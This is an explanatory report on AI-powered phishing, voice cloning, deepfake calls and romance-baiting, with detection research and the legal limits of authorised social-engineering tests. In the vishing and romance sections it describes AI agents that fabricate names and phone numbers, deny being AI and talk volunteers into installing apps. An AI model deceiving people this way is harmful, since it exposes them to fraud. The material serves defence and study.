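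Czybik and colleagues give two different costs for the AI messages. In their introduction, they put the cost of emailing all 3,310 people at $150, or 4.5 cents each. Their itemised account lists $20 for web searches and about $100 for computing, or about $120 in total. That paid for 4,010 emails, because they ran the system for everyone with public information, including the people who then received a different email. The cost was therefore about 3 cents per email, or $99 for 3,310 people. They don't explain the $150, but even at that price a click would cost only 45 cents.

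Generic emails take even less work, because every recipient gets the same text. The rates for Braunschweig employees with public profiles imply the following for a list of 1,000 such people.

| Emails to 1,000 people | Expected clicks | Cost of research and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 59 | Almost nothing |
| Personalised by AI | 104 | $30 |
| Personalised by a researcher | 242 | 117 hours of work |

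Personalisation is more useful to an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, and has a limited list of people to try, than to a fraudster who will take anyone's money and can send more generic emails instead. It also makes a campaign harder to stop. A security team that receives one report of a generic email can search for every other copy, but tailored emails all have different texts, though they may still share senders or web addresses.

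A click isn't yet a profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate the expected income from one email as

income = m × p × q,

where m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the click rate and q is the share of clicks that lead to payment. They set m at $136, an industry estimate. For q they found no reliable data on phishing, so they borrowed figures from marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. They also allowed one minute of human time and 5 cents in other costs for each AI email.

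With these figures and the lower wage, AI phishing earns $98 an hour after wages, compared with about $1 for an expert working by hand. The researchers conclude that AI can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Because the profit from manual work is so close to zero, a small change in any assumption greatly alters such ratios.

The result also depends on their high click rate. If p is 10.4%, as at Braunschweig, the same formula gives a profit of about $15 an hour at the lower wage and a loss of about $18 an hour at the American one. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system cost $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. At their own click rate, a fraudster at the lower wage would recover this after 9,878 emails. At 10.4% it would take about 66,000, more than eight times the number of staff at the university. Coding models have probably made the system much cheaper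 to build since then, and a fully automatic one might not need the minute of human time. AI makes personalised phishing cheaper, but any estimate of how profitable it is remains a guess because nobody knows q.

When organisations test their own staff with simulated phishing, click rates may overstate how many people would give away a password, since most who click may never enter one. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked credentials and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

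### Detecting the messages automatically

Conventional spam filters seem to do badly against these emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of them through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email can differ from an honest one only in the sender's intentions, so there may be nothing wrong with the text.

A language model can do much better than that filter. Heiding and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, with the sender's address and subject line, and asked how suspicious each one was. They report that it caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. It caught all 301 phishing emails that AI had written, and the ten it missed were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails. GPT-4o did far worse, catching only 15% of the AI emails that had gone to the volunteers and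 wrongly flagging two of the genuine emails.

The test included only those 18 genuine emails, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would still flag none of 18 genuine emails about one time in twenty. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter, as it did with the bank's applicants. If 1% of 10,000 emails were phishing, close to the share that Heiding and colleagues cite, Claude would catch about 97 of them. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the genuine emails would add 99 false alarms, so half of its warnings would be wrong.

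The AI-written emails in the test were also quite similar, since they all came from the same tool and instructions. The test had no separate group of legitimate emails written with AI, which are now common, so it's unclear whether Claude was partly reacting to the AI writing style.

Screening emails for phishing is affordable, though it costs the defender more than writing them costs the attacker. Heiding and colleagues estimate that, at 2025 prices, GPT-5 could check 1,000 emails for $3.36. If ten of them are phishing, that is about 34 cents per phishing email, several times what it cost to write, because the defender also pays to check the legitimate emails. Screening may still be worthwhile, since one successful fraud costs far more.

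Other researchers have built specialised detectors, and *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reviews some of their results. The review credits Bethany and colleagues, who studied AI-written phishing against about 9,000 staff of one organisation for 11 months, with a detector that identified 98.96% of such emails. Another detector, trained only on conventional phishing and legitimate emails, reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. F1 combines the share of phishing caught with the share of warnings that are correct. This result is encouraging because the detector's training data contained no AI-written phishing, but 333 emails from one collection are a narrow test, and attackers can change their methods.

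A detector's instructions also affect how well it identifies phishing. The models in Heiding and colleagues' first trials did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was, although some, such as Mistral, then flagged many genuine emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI agents that managed an inbox and decided for themselves what to trust missed more than 97% of phishing under the worst instructions, which the researchers had optimised to make them fail. The studies it cites found that people fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing.

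Czybik and colleagues place the most emphasis on limiting the damage from messages that get through, because some will always get past both software and people. A second login step can make a stolen password useless on its own, and restricting an account's permissions limits what an intruder can do with it. Neither measure would have protected Denise, because she made the payment herself.

Joan's first email would also have been hard for a filter to catch, because it contained no link and asked for nothing. The best clue was the sender's address, which had one more letter than Keswick's. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude's explanations of why an email was suspicious often mentioned the sender's address. Software that compared new senders with Tolworth's list of suppliers could have detected the extra letter without analysing the message.

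## Cloned voices, live video and long conversations

Joan Pell could spend an afternoon on each email to Denise. On the phone she has a second or two to answer before the silence becomes awkward, and Denise can ask her anything. Posing as somebody Denise knows is harder still. If the fraudster had rung as Alan Rudd, Keswick's credit controller, Denise might have asked how his daughter's wedding went. Software can copy Alan's voice from a recording, but the fraudster is unlikely to learn about the wedding from it.

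### How a voice is cloned

A voice cloner typically has two parts, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). An encoder reduces a recording to a set of numbers that describe the voice, and a decoder applies them to new text or to another person's speech. A fraudster who speaks while the software changes the voice can respond almost as fast as in a normal conversation. If the software reads text instead, a person has to type each answer or a language model has to generate it.

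*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) made clones for its listening tests by giving a commercial service each speaker's answers to just two prompts. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used about four minutes of audio per speaker for its clones.

### Whether listeners can tell

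A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies, so researchers test the two separately. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners didn't know that some of the voices were artificial. Tang and Groh (2026) ran a similar test in *VIPBench* with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures.

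| The two clips | Judged the same person, Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Judged the same person, Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Barrington and colleagues' clones look much more convincing, but their real recordings also scored higher. If two different people mark the bottom of the scale and two real recordings of one person mark the top, the clones get

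(83 − 11) ÷ (100 − 11) ≈ 0.81 and (59 − 26) ÷ (69 − 26) ≈ 0.77

of the way up. On that measure the two studies nearly agree. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from different interviews and podcasts, which probably made each person sound less consistent. Their listeners thought that two real recordings of one person came from different people 31% of the time. A caller who sounds slightly unlike himself may therefore just have a cold.

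Other experiments asked whether a single voice was human or AI-generated.

| Study | Listeners | AI voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, AI voices that copy nobody | 50 | 41% | 81% |
| Müller and Choong, 138 speech systems | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |

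In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones. They did much better with invented voices, which suggests that a clone keeps some of the naturalness of the voice it copies. Both experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them human when they were mixed with invented voices and only 62% when they were mixed with clones, so the more convincing fakes made people doubt genuine speech. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made the real voices sound less human than usual.

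Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found growing doubt over a longer period when they repeated an online listening game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious and are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. But greater suspicion alone would have led people to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. The pooled figures imply that sensitivity (d′, the measure used earlier for faces) fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. People seem to have become more suspicious and less able to tell real speech from fake, probably because the fakes improved.

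The average also includes many older systems. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, close to the 60.8% in Barrington and colleagues' test. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall and 84% on one of the newest families of open models. They warn that such detectors often do worse on systems they weren't trained on.

Scam calls may be harder to judge than neutral sentences. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners the openings of 16 fraudulent calls, half read by people and half by generic AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Both versions contained the same scripted "ums" and pauses, which the listeners tended to take as signs of a human speaker. Only two people recorded the human versions, so their delivery could account for much of the result.

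Denise knows Alan's voice, whereas most listeners in these experiments were hearing strangers. There is less evidence on familiar voices, but it is not reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Barnekow and colleagues that used the cloned voice of a professor the participants knew. They recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. Familiarity may help more if the speaker has a strong accent. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports that listeners found clones of accented speakers less like the originals and easier to understand, so Denise might notice if Alan's Glaswegian accent became easier to follow.

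### Face swaps in a live call

Face-swapping software has to redraw the caller's face in every frame of a live call. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 such tools and found that many were still imperfect, though some were already convincing in real time. According to 404 Media's *The Chinese Deepfake Software Powering Scams*, journalists obtained one program that scammers use in ordinary WhatsApp, Teams and Zoom calls. An extract from their investigation in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* puts its makers' revenue at more than $4 million. The program was probably based on free tools, so buyers were mainly paying for technical support.

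People often suggest asking a suspicious caller to turn their head or pass a hand across their face. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested such requests in 108 video sessions. Six volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions, and in the other 72 they used two publicly available tools to replace their faces with other people's. A detector gave each session a suspicion score.

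When the volunteers sat still, a random swapped session scored higher than a random genuine one 87.8% of the time. This rose to 98.8% when averaged over a series of requested movements. Movement seems to expose swaps, but not every movement helped. When volunteers covered part of their face, one of the tools was harder to detect than when they sat still. Changes of expression made no clear difference. With only six volunteers, the ranking of individual gestures is uncertain.

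Each volunteer also took longer to complete the requests with a false face, typically by about one second. A poor connection can easily cause a delay of that length on an ordinary video call, so the delay would be weak evidence by itself. The full system, which combined several signals, missed two of the 72 swaps and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Firc and colleagues measured what software could detect in the picture, and someone watching a small window during a meeting may notice much less.

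*PITCH* (2024) applied the same idea to voices, asking callers to perform tasks that cloning software handled badly. People helped by a machine were right 79.4% of the time. Dividing the decisions between people and the machine raised this to 84.5%, but the machine alone reached 87.7%.

### The Arup case

The best-known fraud by deepfake video call took place at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It said the company needed to carry out a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts at first but set them aside. He joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and received instructions to make the payments.

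Over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. The money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January.

The police and the company have both confirmed the main points, so these events are fairly well established. According to Tech Monitor, Arup told the Financial Times that "fake voices and images were used" and that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The fraudsters therefore seem to have succeeded by persuasion, without breaking into its network.

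Accounts of the call differ. A senior police officer, Baron Chan, said that the fraudsters had impersonated everyone on it except the victim, using video and audio of the real people from YouTube. The law firm Stewarts mentions only one deepfake, of the finance chief. Chan also said that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Research on live face swaps, including Firc and colleagues' paper, often cites Arup as an example of the threat, but according to the police, nobody swapped a face live in that case. Chan was speaking early in the investigation, and neither the police nor Arup has published a recording, but his version is still the best available because it comes from the people who had the evidence. None of these reports identifies the fraudsters, and the police had arrested nobody when Hong Kong Free Press and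 Stewarts wrote.

If Chan is right, the fraudsters used a recording, which avoided the lag and wrong answers that can expose a live impersonation. But a recording can't respond to questions, so almost any direct question to the finance chief might have ended the fraud. An employee who joins a meeting of senior managers to receive instructions may well ask nothing. This employee also had most of a week between the first and last transfers when he could have called London to check.

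### Automated phone calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a participant foiled an AI caller with a question. Vishing is phishing by voice. The caller claimed to run a partner company and asked for the chief executive's direct number. When the participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it made one up, Jonathan Smith, and described several meetings with him. The answer was plausible, but the participant had the correct name in front of them and hung up.

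The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at a fictional company. Each received three calls from AI callers, one of which tried to obtain the chief executive's number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All of it was fictional. The participants didn't know that the callers were automated or that one was dishonest. The researchers gave four groups of 60 increasingly strong warnings. The published counts of failed calls imply the following results.

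| Instructions to the participants | Gave the caller the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A stronger warning that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Warnings more than halved the share of participants who gave the information away, but a third of the best-informed still did. These percentages don't predict what real secretaries would do, because the participants had nothing to lose and their task was to help callers. A real employee might know everyone in the IT department and would probably hesitate longer over their own social security number. The study also had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than an ordinary fraudster.

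The system also sounded artificial by today's standards. It had to transcribe the participant's words, generate a reply and turn that into speech, and in a quarter of the calls the average delay was more than 2.1 seconds. It sometimes mistook a pause for the end of a sentence and interrupted people who were spelling out a password. When told afterwards that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated that figure, but if it is accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who gave the information away believed they were talking to a machine. Many honest companies use automated callers, so recognising one doesn't necessarily reveal a fraud.

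### A relationship over a week

Text messages make a false identity easier to present, because a reply after several minutes seems normal. Keeping the identity consistent over time is difficult, because a language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once and a fraudulent friendship may run to thousands of messages.

In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Many had been trafficked and forced to write to strangers under threat of violence. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff had the job of finding targets and winning their trust, and senior staff then took over to extract the money.

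All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that their operation used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, improve the tone or draft a reply. The operations also routinely used brief video calls with a swapped face to "prove" that the persona was real. None of the insiders described a language model running the whole relationship, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper. Models have changed a lot since those interviews, so this may no longer be true.

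Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the trust-building alone. They asked volunteers from a university community to chat on WhatsApp with two new partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent, which received summaries of the previous days so that it could stay consistent. The human partners had six hours of training in the scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

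Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner significantly more on the combined trust score (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner. Participants sent most of their messages to the AI and described it as a good listener. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The AI made serious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but people accepted its apologies. Some asked whether it was an AI and believed its denial.

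Ten of the 22 people (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Everyone met both partners, so the comparison depends on those who complied with only one of them. If six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, the difference would be just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). If the split was seven to one, it wouldn't be (p ≈ 0.07). The paper doesn't give the split. The apps were also different, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human.

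Ashraf overstates these figures by citing them as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust. The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their normal work, whereas professional scammers have months of practice. The finding that the AI kept up a believable friendship for a week is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how skilled the human partners were.

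Ethical requirements limited how closely the experiment could resemble the crime. The ethics board allowed the deception only if the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging. Conversations had to stay platonic, with no links, pictures or calls. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and told everyone the truth at the end. Nobody could ask for money, and installing an app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas most real targets stop replying early on.

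Some researchers avoid these constraints by having models play both the scammer and the victim. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 such dialogues, and *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) simulates a marketplace fraud in the same way. These simulations can compare many tactics without harming anyone, but a model playing the victim isn't lonely and has no savings, so its compliance rate is poor evidence of how often people would comply.

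### Checking through a second channel

Denise rang the number in Joan's email signature instead of the one in Tolworth's files. A useful check uses a channel that the target had before the request arrived. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) warned in *Discussion Paper* that nobody could trust voice and video calls on their content alone. Ringing back on a known number avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the content, and the real Alan won't confirm a request he never made, even if the clone of his voice was perfect.

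Suppose a fake is good enough to convince everyone who sees or hears it. The share of attempts that succeed is then

(1 − c) + c × i,

where c is the share of requests that staff check and i is the chance that the fraudster controls the second channel too. If staff check 90% of requests and fraudsters intercept 2% of the checks, about 12% of attempts succeed, and 10 of those 12 percentage points come from requests that nobody checked. Better fakes don't change the result.

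Calling back also protects honest callers, because it clears them in minutes. If 10 calls in 1,000 used a cloned voice, listeners as accurate as those in Barrington and colleagues' study would catch about six of the clones and wrongly suspect more than 320 genuine callers.

If two people spend ten minutes each on a callback, it costs about $11.50 at the US average wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing. That is trivial compared with a payment of £40,000 but too much for every routine call, so companies have to decide which requests need a callback. Changes to bank details, unusual payments and password resets are obvious candidates. The delay may matter more than the wages. When someone in Hong Kong starts work in the morning, it is the middle of the night in London, and waiting feels like disobedience when a request is marked urgent and secret.

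Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how often people check when no rule requires it. Of the 240 participants, 48 (20%) put the caller off by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for it by email, while 52% gave the information. When another participant asked the AI caller for its phone number, it said it understood the need for verification and invented a "direct line". Anyone who relied on a number like that would have repeated Denise's mistake. At Arup, contacting headquarters exposed the fraud, but only after the employee had made all 15 transfers.

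A personal question, like the one about the wedding, is a weaker form of the same check. It works if only the real person would know the answer, so it fails if the fraudster has read Alan's emails or Alan has posted the photographs. A wrong answer is a good reason to hang up, but the callback is still needed after a correct one.

This defence does not work against romance-baiting, because the new friend is invented and the victim has only the contact details that the friend supplied. The victim can instead check the investment platform with a financial regulator, after finding the regulator's contact details independently. That check works regardless of who is writing the messages.

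## Authorised testing and its legal limits

Suppose Tolworth Pumps makes a new rule after losing its monthly payment to "Joan Pell". Before changing a supplier's bank details, staff must ring the supplier on the number in the company's files. To find out whether staff follow the rule, the company hires testers to try what Joan did. Tolworth can permit them to deceive its own staff but not to forge a passport or pose as a real supplier, so the testers need other ways to test the same weakness.

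### The contract and the plan

NIST recommends recording the client's permission in a document called the rules of engagement, which lets testers do things company policy normally forbids. It names everyone on the test team, sets the dates and hours, and states what the client allows and prohibits. The head of the test team and the client's senior management sign it. NIST also advises involving lawyers in any intrusive test.

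NIST wrote mainly about computers, and its example of an exclusion is a payroll database too important to risk, which the test plan should identify by name and network address. A social engineering test needs a similar list of people, devices and subjects to avoid. Tolworth might exclude a clerk who has just returned from sick leave, all private phones, and any story about redundancies or a relative's accident.

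Testers who visit a building should carry a signed form with the contact details of someone who will answer the phone during the visit, in case a guard or the police question them.

Banks in Europe follow a much more detailed procedure, which the European Central Bank (ECB) coordinates. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes tests in which a red team targets an institution's live systems, imitating the attackers most likely to target that institution. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). TIBER-EU gives guidance on how to run the tests, but DORA and its technical standards take precedence (ECB, 2025).

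| Stage of a TIBER-EU test | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the scope, assessing risks and hiring providers | Up to 6 months |
| Researching likely attackers and choosing scenarios | About 4–6 weeks |
| Writing the test plan | About 2–3 weeks |
| Attacking | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and joint exercises with the defenders | Up to 10 weeks |
| Feedback, summary and plan for repairs | Up to 8 weeks |

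A test that used all the time allowed would last well over a year. Tolworth could test its callback rule in a fortnight.

The contract for a TIBER-EU test must rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the testers must also state their ethical limits for social engineering and how they will protect people's privacy. The guidance doesn't set those limits, so the testers propose them and the client has to decide whether they are strict enough.

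### From the first message to the debriefing

During a TIBER-EU test, only a small control team at the bank knows that the attack is fake. Its members hold positions where they will hear about serious incidents, so they can stop a colleague from reporting it to the police. They can halt the test at any time if it might damage a system. Tolworth's contact would need the same power in case an employee became distressed.

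A real attack may happen during the test. To help the control team tell the two apart, the testers give it their domain names and email addresses in advance, as far as possible. If they use AI, it would make sense to list every invented name and cloned voice as well. If the testers find a real intruder, NIST recommends that they report it immediately and leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds.

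Real attackers have more time than testers and don't limit themselves to legal methods. TIBER-EU makes up for this with "leg-ups", in which the control team gives the testers access or information that they couldn't obtain themselves. For example, a criminal might bribe a technician for a password. The testers can't do that, but the control team can give them an ordinary account to show what a criminal could do with it. The test doesn't show whether the technician would have taken the bribe.

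A test can collect a lot of personal data. The research for a TIBER-EU test may include employees' usernames, passwords and social media posts. NIST says the plan should cover how testers store, send and later remove this material. As part of the clean-up after a TIBER-EU test, the testers delete or change any passwords they compromised.

The defenders in a TIBER-EU test learn about it when the attacks end. The testers have four weeks to report which methods worked and which failed, but the organisation does not pass or fail the test. The defenders then write their own account of what they noticed. Both sides review the attack together and also hold a joint exercise, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls purple teaming.

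### How the Braunschweig test was approved

An institution's consent to a phishing experiment can involve several offices. For their experiment at TU Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues obtained approval from the data protection officers of the university and of their own institute. The university's security officer and administration, including its presidency, reviewed the design. The university's personnel council, elected by employees, had approved the regular phishing training that the experiment became part of.

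The employees themselves did not consent and could not withdraw. The council had accepted that the training was compulsory. Neither institution has an ethics board of the kind common at American universities. Czybik and colleagues argue that the experiment added little risk, because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway and the researchers checked all the personalised ones by hand.

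This is a reasonable defence of the emails, but it doesn't cover the research behind them. Ordinary training wouldn't have involved collecting public information about 4,010 people and having a language model write a profile of each. Around 600 of them then received only a generic email, as a comparison group. The researchers kept the profiles on their own secured servers, committed to deleting them after the study, and never linked clicks to individuals.

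Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise and posed no security risk. The page also invited them to complete a survey about how plausible the email was and why they had clicked, but only 19 of the 498 people who clicked did so. A week after the last email, all participants received a message saying that the exercise was over. The survey wasn't designed to find out whether anyone was upset, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about harm.

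### Where testers use AI

Written messages, like those at Braunschweig, are the best-documented use of AI in tests of an organisation's own staff. Evidence on other kinds of AI deception comes mostly from experiments with recruited participants. Figueiredo and colleagues had automated callers speak to people playing secretaries at a fictional company, Gressel and colleagues had an AI friend chat with volunteers, and Ren and colleagues showed altered financial documents to freelancers.

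Very little public evidence shows how often commercial testers use cloned voices or long-running personas, or whether these reveal weaknesses that a human caller would miss. Secrecy is probably one reason. TIBER-EU requires code names for the institutions tested and strict control over who sees the reports. A testing firm that does publish an account also has an interest in choosing a successful test.

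The TIBER-EU rules can accommodate such techniques. Each test has at least three scenarios, usually based on what known attackers do, so testers could model one on a criminal group that clones voices. They may also use one scenario for methods that nobody has seen yet but they expect in future.

AI makes it cheap to produce messages, but someone still has to check them. Czybik and colleagues removed four emails from their study as inappropriate, and suspect that the models had hallucinated. If checking took 30 seconds per email, reading all 3,310 personalised emails would have taken

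3,310 × 30 seconds ≈ 28 hours.

At the US average wage of $34.55 an hour, that is about $950, nearly ten times what the emails cost to produce, and a criminal can skip this step.

An AI caller generates its words during the call, so nobody can check them in advance. A test that uses one therefore needs firm limits on what the caller may ask for, and preferably a person listening who can end the call.

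Testers also have to consider where employees' data goes, because pasting an employee's profile into a commercial chatbot gives it to another company. Czybik and colleagues ran models on their own hardware partly because of the university's privacy requirements.

### What a client can't authorise

The ECB expects that a client's consent will resolve many of the legal concerns about a test, but it still prohibits illegal and unethical acts. It tells institutions to get a legal analysis first, because some methods are sensitive even with consent, such as collecting employees' passwords and sending people into the building under a false identity.

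Tolworth can't authorise testers to use someone else's name or voice. If the testers wrote as Keswick Castings, they would be using the reputation of a company that hadn't agreed to it, and a confused employee might ring Keswick to complain. NIST says that when part of a client's system runs on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing. The same principle should apply to names and voices, so the testers would need consent from Keswick to use its name and from Alan Rudd to clone his voice.

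A false LinkedIn profile causes a similar problem. LinkedIn doesn't allow invented members, and a contract with Tolworth doesn't change that. Breaking LinkedIn's rules isn't necessarily a crime. The profile would also deceive people outside Tolworth, and anyone who connected with it would make it look more trustworthy to others, as Katie Jones's connections did.

### False identity documents in American and German law

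Forging a government document is the clearest example of an act that a private client can't authorise. The main American federal law on this is the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with identification documents*, usually called section 1028, and four of its offences are the most relevant here.

| Act | What the person must know or intend | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
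| Producing a false identity document | They act knowingly and without lawful authority | 15 years for a US federal document, birth certificate, driving licence or personal identity card, or for more than five documents of any kind; otherwise 5 years |
| Making, passing on or possessing a template or other tool for producing false documents | They intend it to be used for that purpose | 15 years |
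| Possessing five or more false documents | They intend to use them or pass them on unlawfully | 5 years |
| Using another person's name, number or biometric data without lawful authority | They intend to break federal law or commit a state felony, or to help someone else do so | 5 years, or 15 if the offender gains at least $1,000 within a year |

The first offence poses the greatest legal risk to a tester because it doesn't require intent to defraud. Someone who forges a driving licence to test a receptionist still produces it knowingly, and the client has no power to authorise that. The fourth offence requires a criminal purpose, so a tester who uses a real employee's name in an otherwise lawful test faces much less risk.

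The law exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and activity under the federal witness protection law. It has no exemption for private security testers.

Section 1028 can also apply to images of identity documents. It covers documents of a type commonly accepted for identification that appear to come from a government, and doesn't require them to exist on paper or plastic. In 2000 Congress added templates and computer files to the law's list of forgers' tools and made clear that the law covers electronic transfers. A tool counts only if it is specifically configured or primarily used for making identity documents, which seems to describe OnlyFake's website well but not a general image generator.

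The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described the OnlyFake charge as among the first for digital fake identity documents. Nazarenko pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether a picture of a passport counts as a document. The case is still a strong warning to testers that prosecutors will treat such pictures as false documents.

Federal prosecutors still use Section 1028. TRAC's *Fraud and related activity in connection with identification documents*, a page of federal court statistics, lists 166 prosecutions and 238 convictions under it in fiscal year 2026 through March. Convictions can outnumber prosecutions because some come from cases that began earlier. The totals don't separate cases involving images of identity documents from those involving physical cards.

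Section 267 of the German Criminal Code covers forged documents, and section 269 covers forged data intended to provide proof. Both offences require the purpose of deceiving someone in legal dealings, unlike the first American offence. A tester who forged a passport only to show a client's managers how easy it was could therefore argue that they did not mean to deceive anyone. That argument would be much weaker if the tester showed the passport to a receptionist, since the purpose of that test is to deceive the receptionist. Even the demonstration to managers would be risky, because Germany has separate offences for preparing to forge official identity documents and for acquiring false ones.

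### Harmless substitutes

Testers can often avoid these problems by inventing the organisation as well as the person. Before the test, Tolworth's finance director could add a fictional supplier, Wexcombe Fasteners, to the company's files, with a phone number that the testers answer. A persona from Wexcombe then emails Denise about a change of bank and gives a different phone number. If Denise rings the number in the files, the rule has worked. If she changes the account without ringing it, the testers have found the weakness, and the finance director makes sure that no money is sent.

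This test doesn't use a real supplier's name or a real bank's letter. It is probably easier for Denise to pass than the real fraud was, because she has no long relationship with Wexcombe that would make checking feel rude. If she still fails, that is strong evidence that the rule isn't working.

The same approach works for other parts of a false identity.

| A criminal might use | Testers could use | Question it answers |
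|---|---|---|
| A forged driving licence at reception | A badge from an invented maintenance company | Does reception ring the person the visitor claims to be meeting? |
| The cloned voice of a supplier's manager | The cloned voice of one of the client's own managers, with that manager's written consent | Does the employee ring back? |
| A false LinkedIn profile | Emails from an invented recruiter at a domain the testers own | Do staff open files from strangers? |
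| A bribed employee's password | An account that the control team provides | How far could an intruder get with it? |

A test with an invented badge can't show whether a receptionist would recognise a forged driving licence. But most receptionists would probably struggle to do that, and a call to the host would expose either fake. A bank that needs to know how well its software detects forged licences should look at tests such as RIVR.

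A badge is a safe substitute only if it doesn't look official. Section 1028 covers documents that appear to come from federal, state or city governments, so a false council inspector's card could be a crime. It also covers identity documents from the organisers of events designated by the president as nationally significant.

### Whether simulations and training reduce clicking

Many organisations send staff simulated phishing emails and then train anyone who clicks. Research on this is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found awareness training effective and three that found limited impact.

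At TU Braunschweig, 6.0% of staff fell for simulated password emails in 2024 (5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff), while 4.1% fell for a similar email in the later experiment. This drop is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the training worked, because there was no comparable untrained group. Czybik and colleagues mention that more people may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts. Even after the training, about 10% clicked on the AI-personalised emails.

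Much better evidence comes from the randomised experiment in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees who clicked received one of several kinds of training or, in the control group, none. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. People who had recently completed the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

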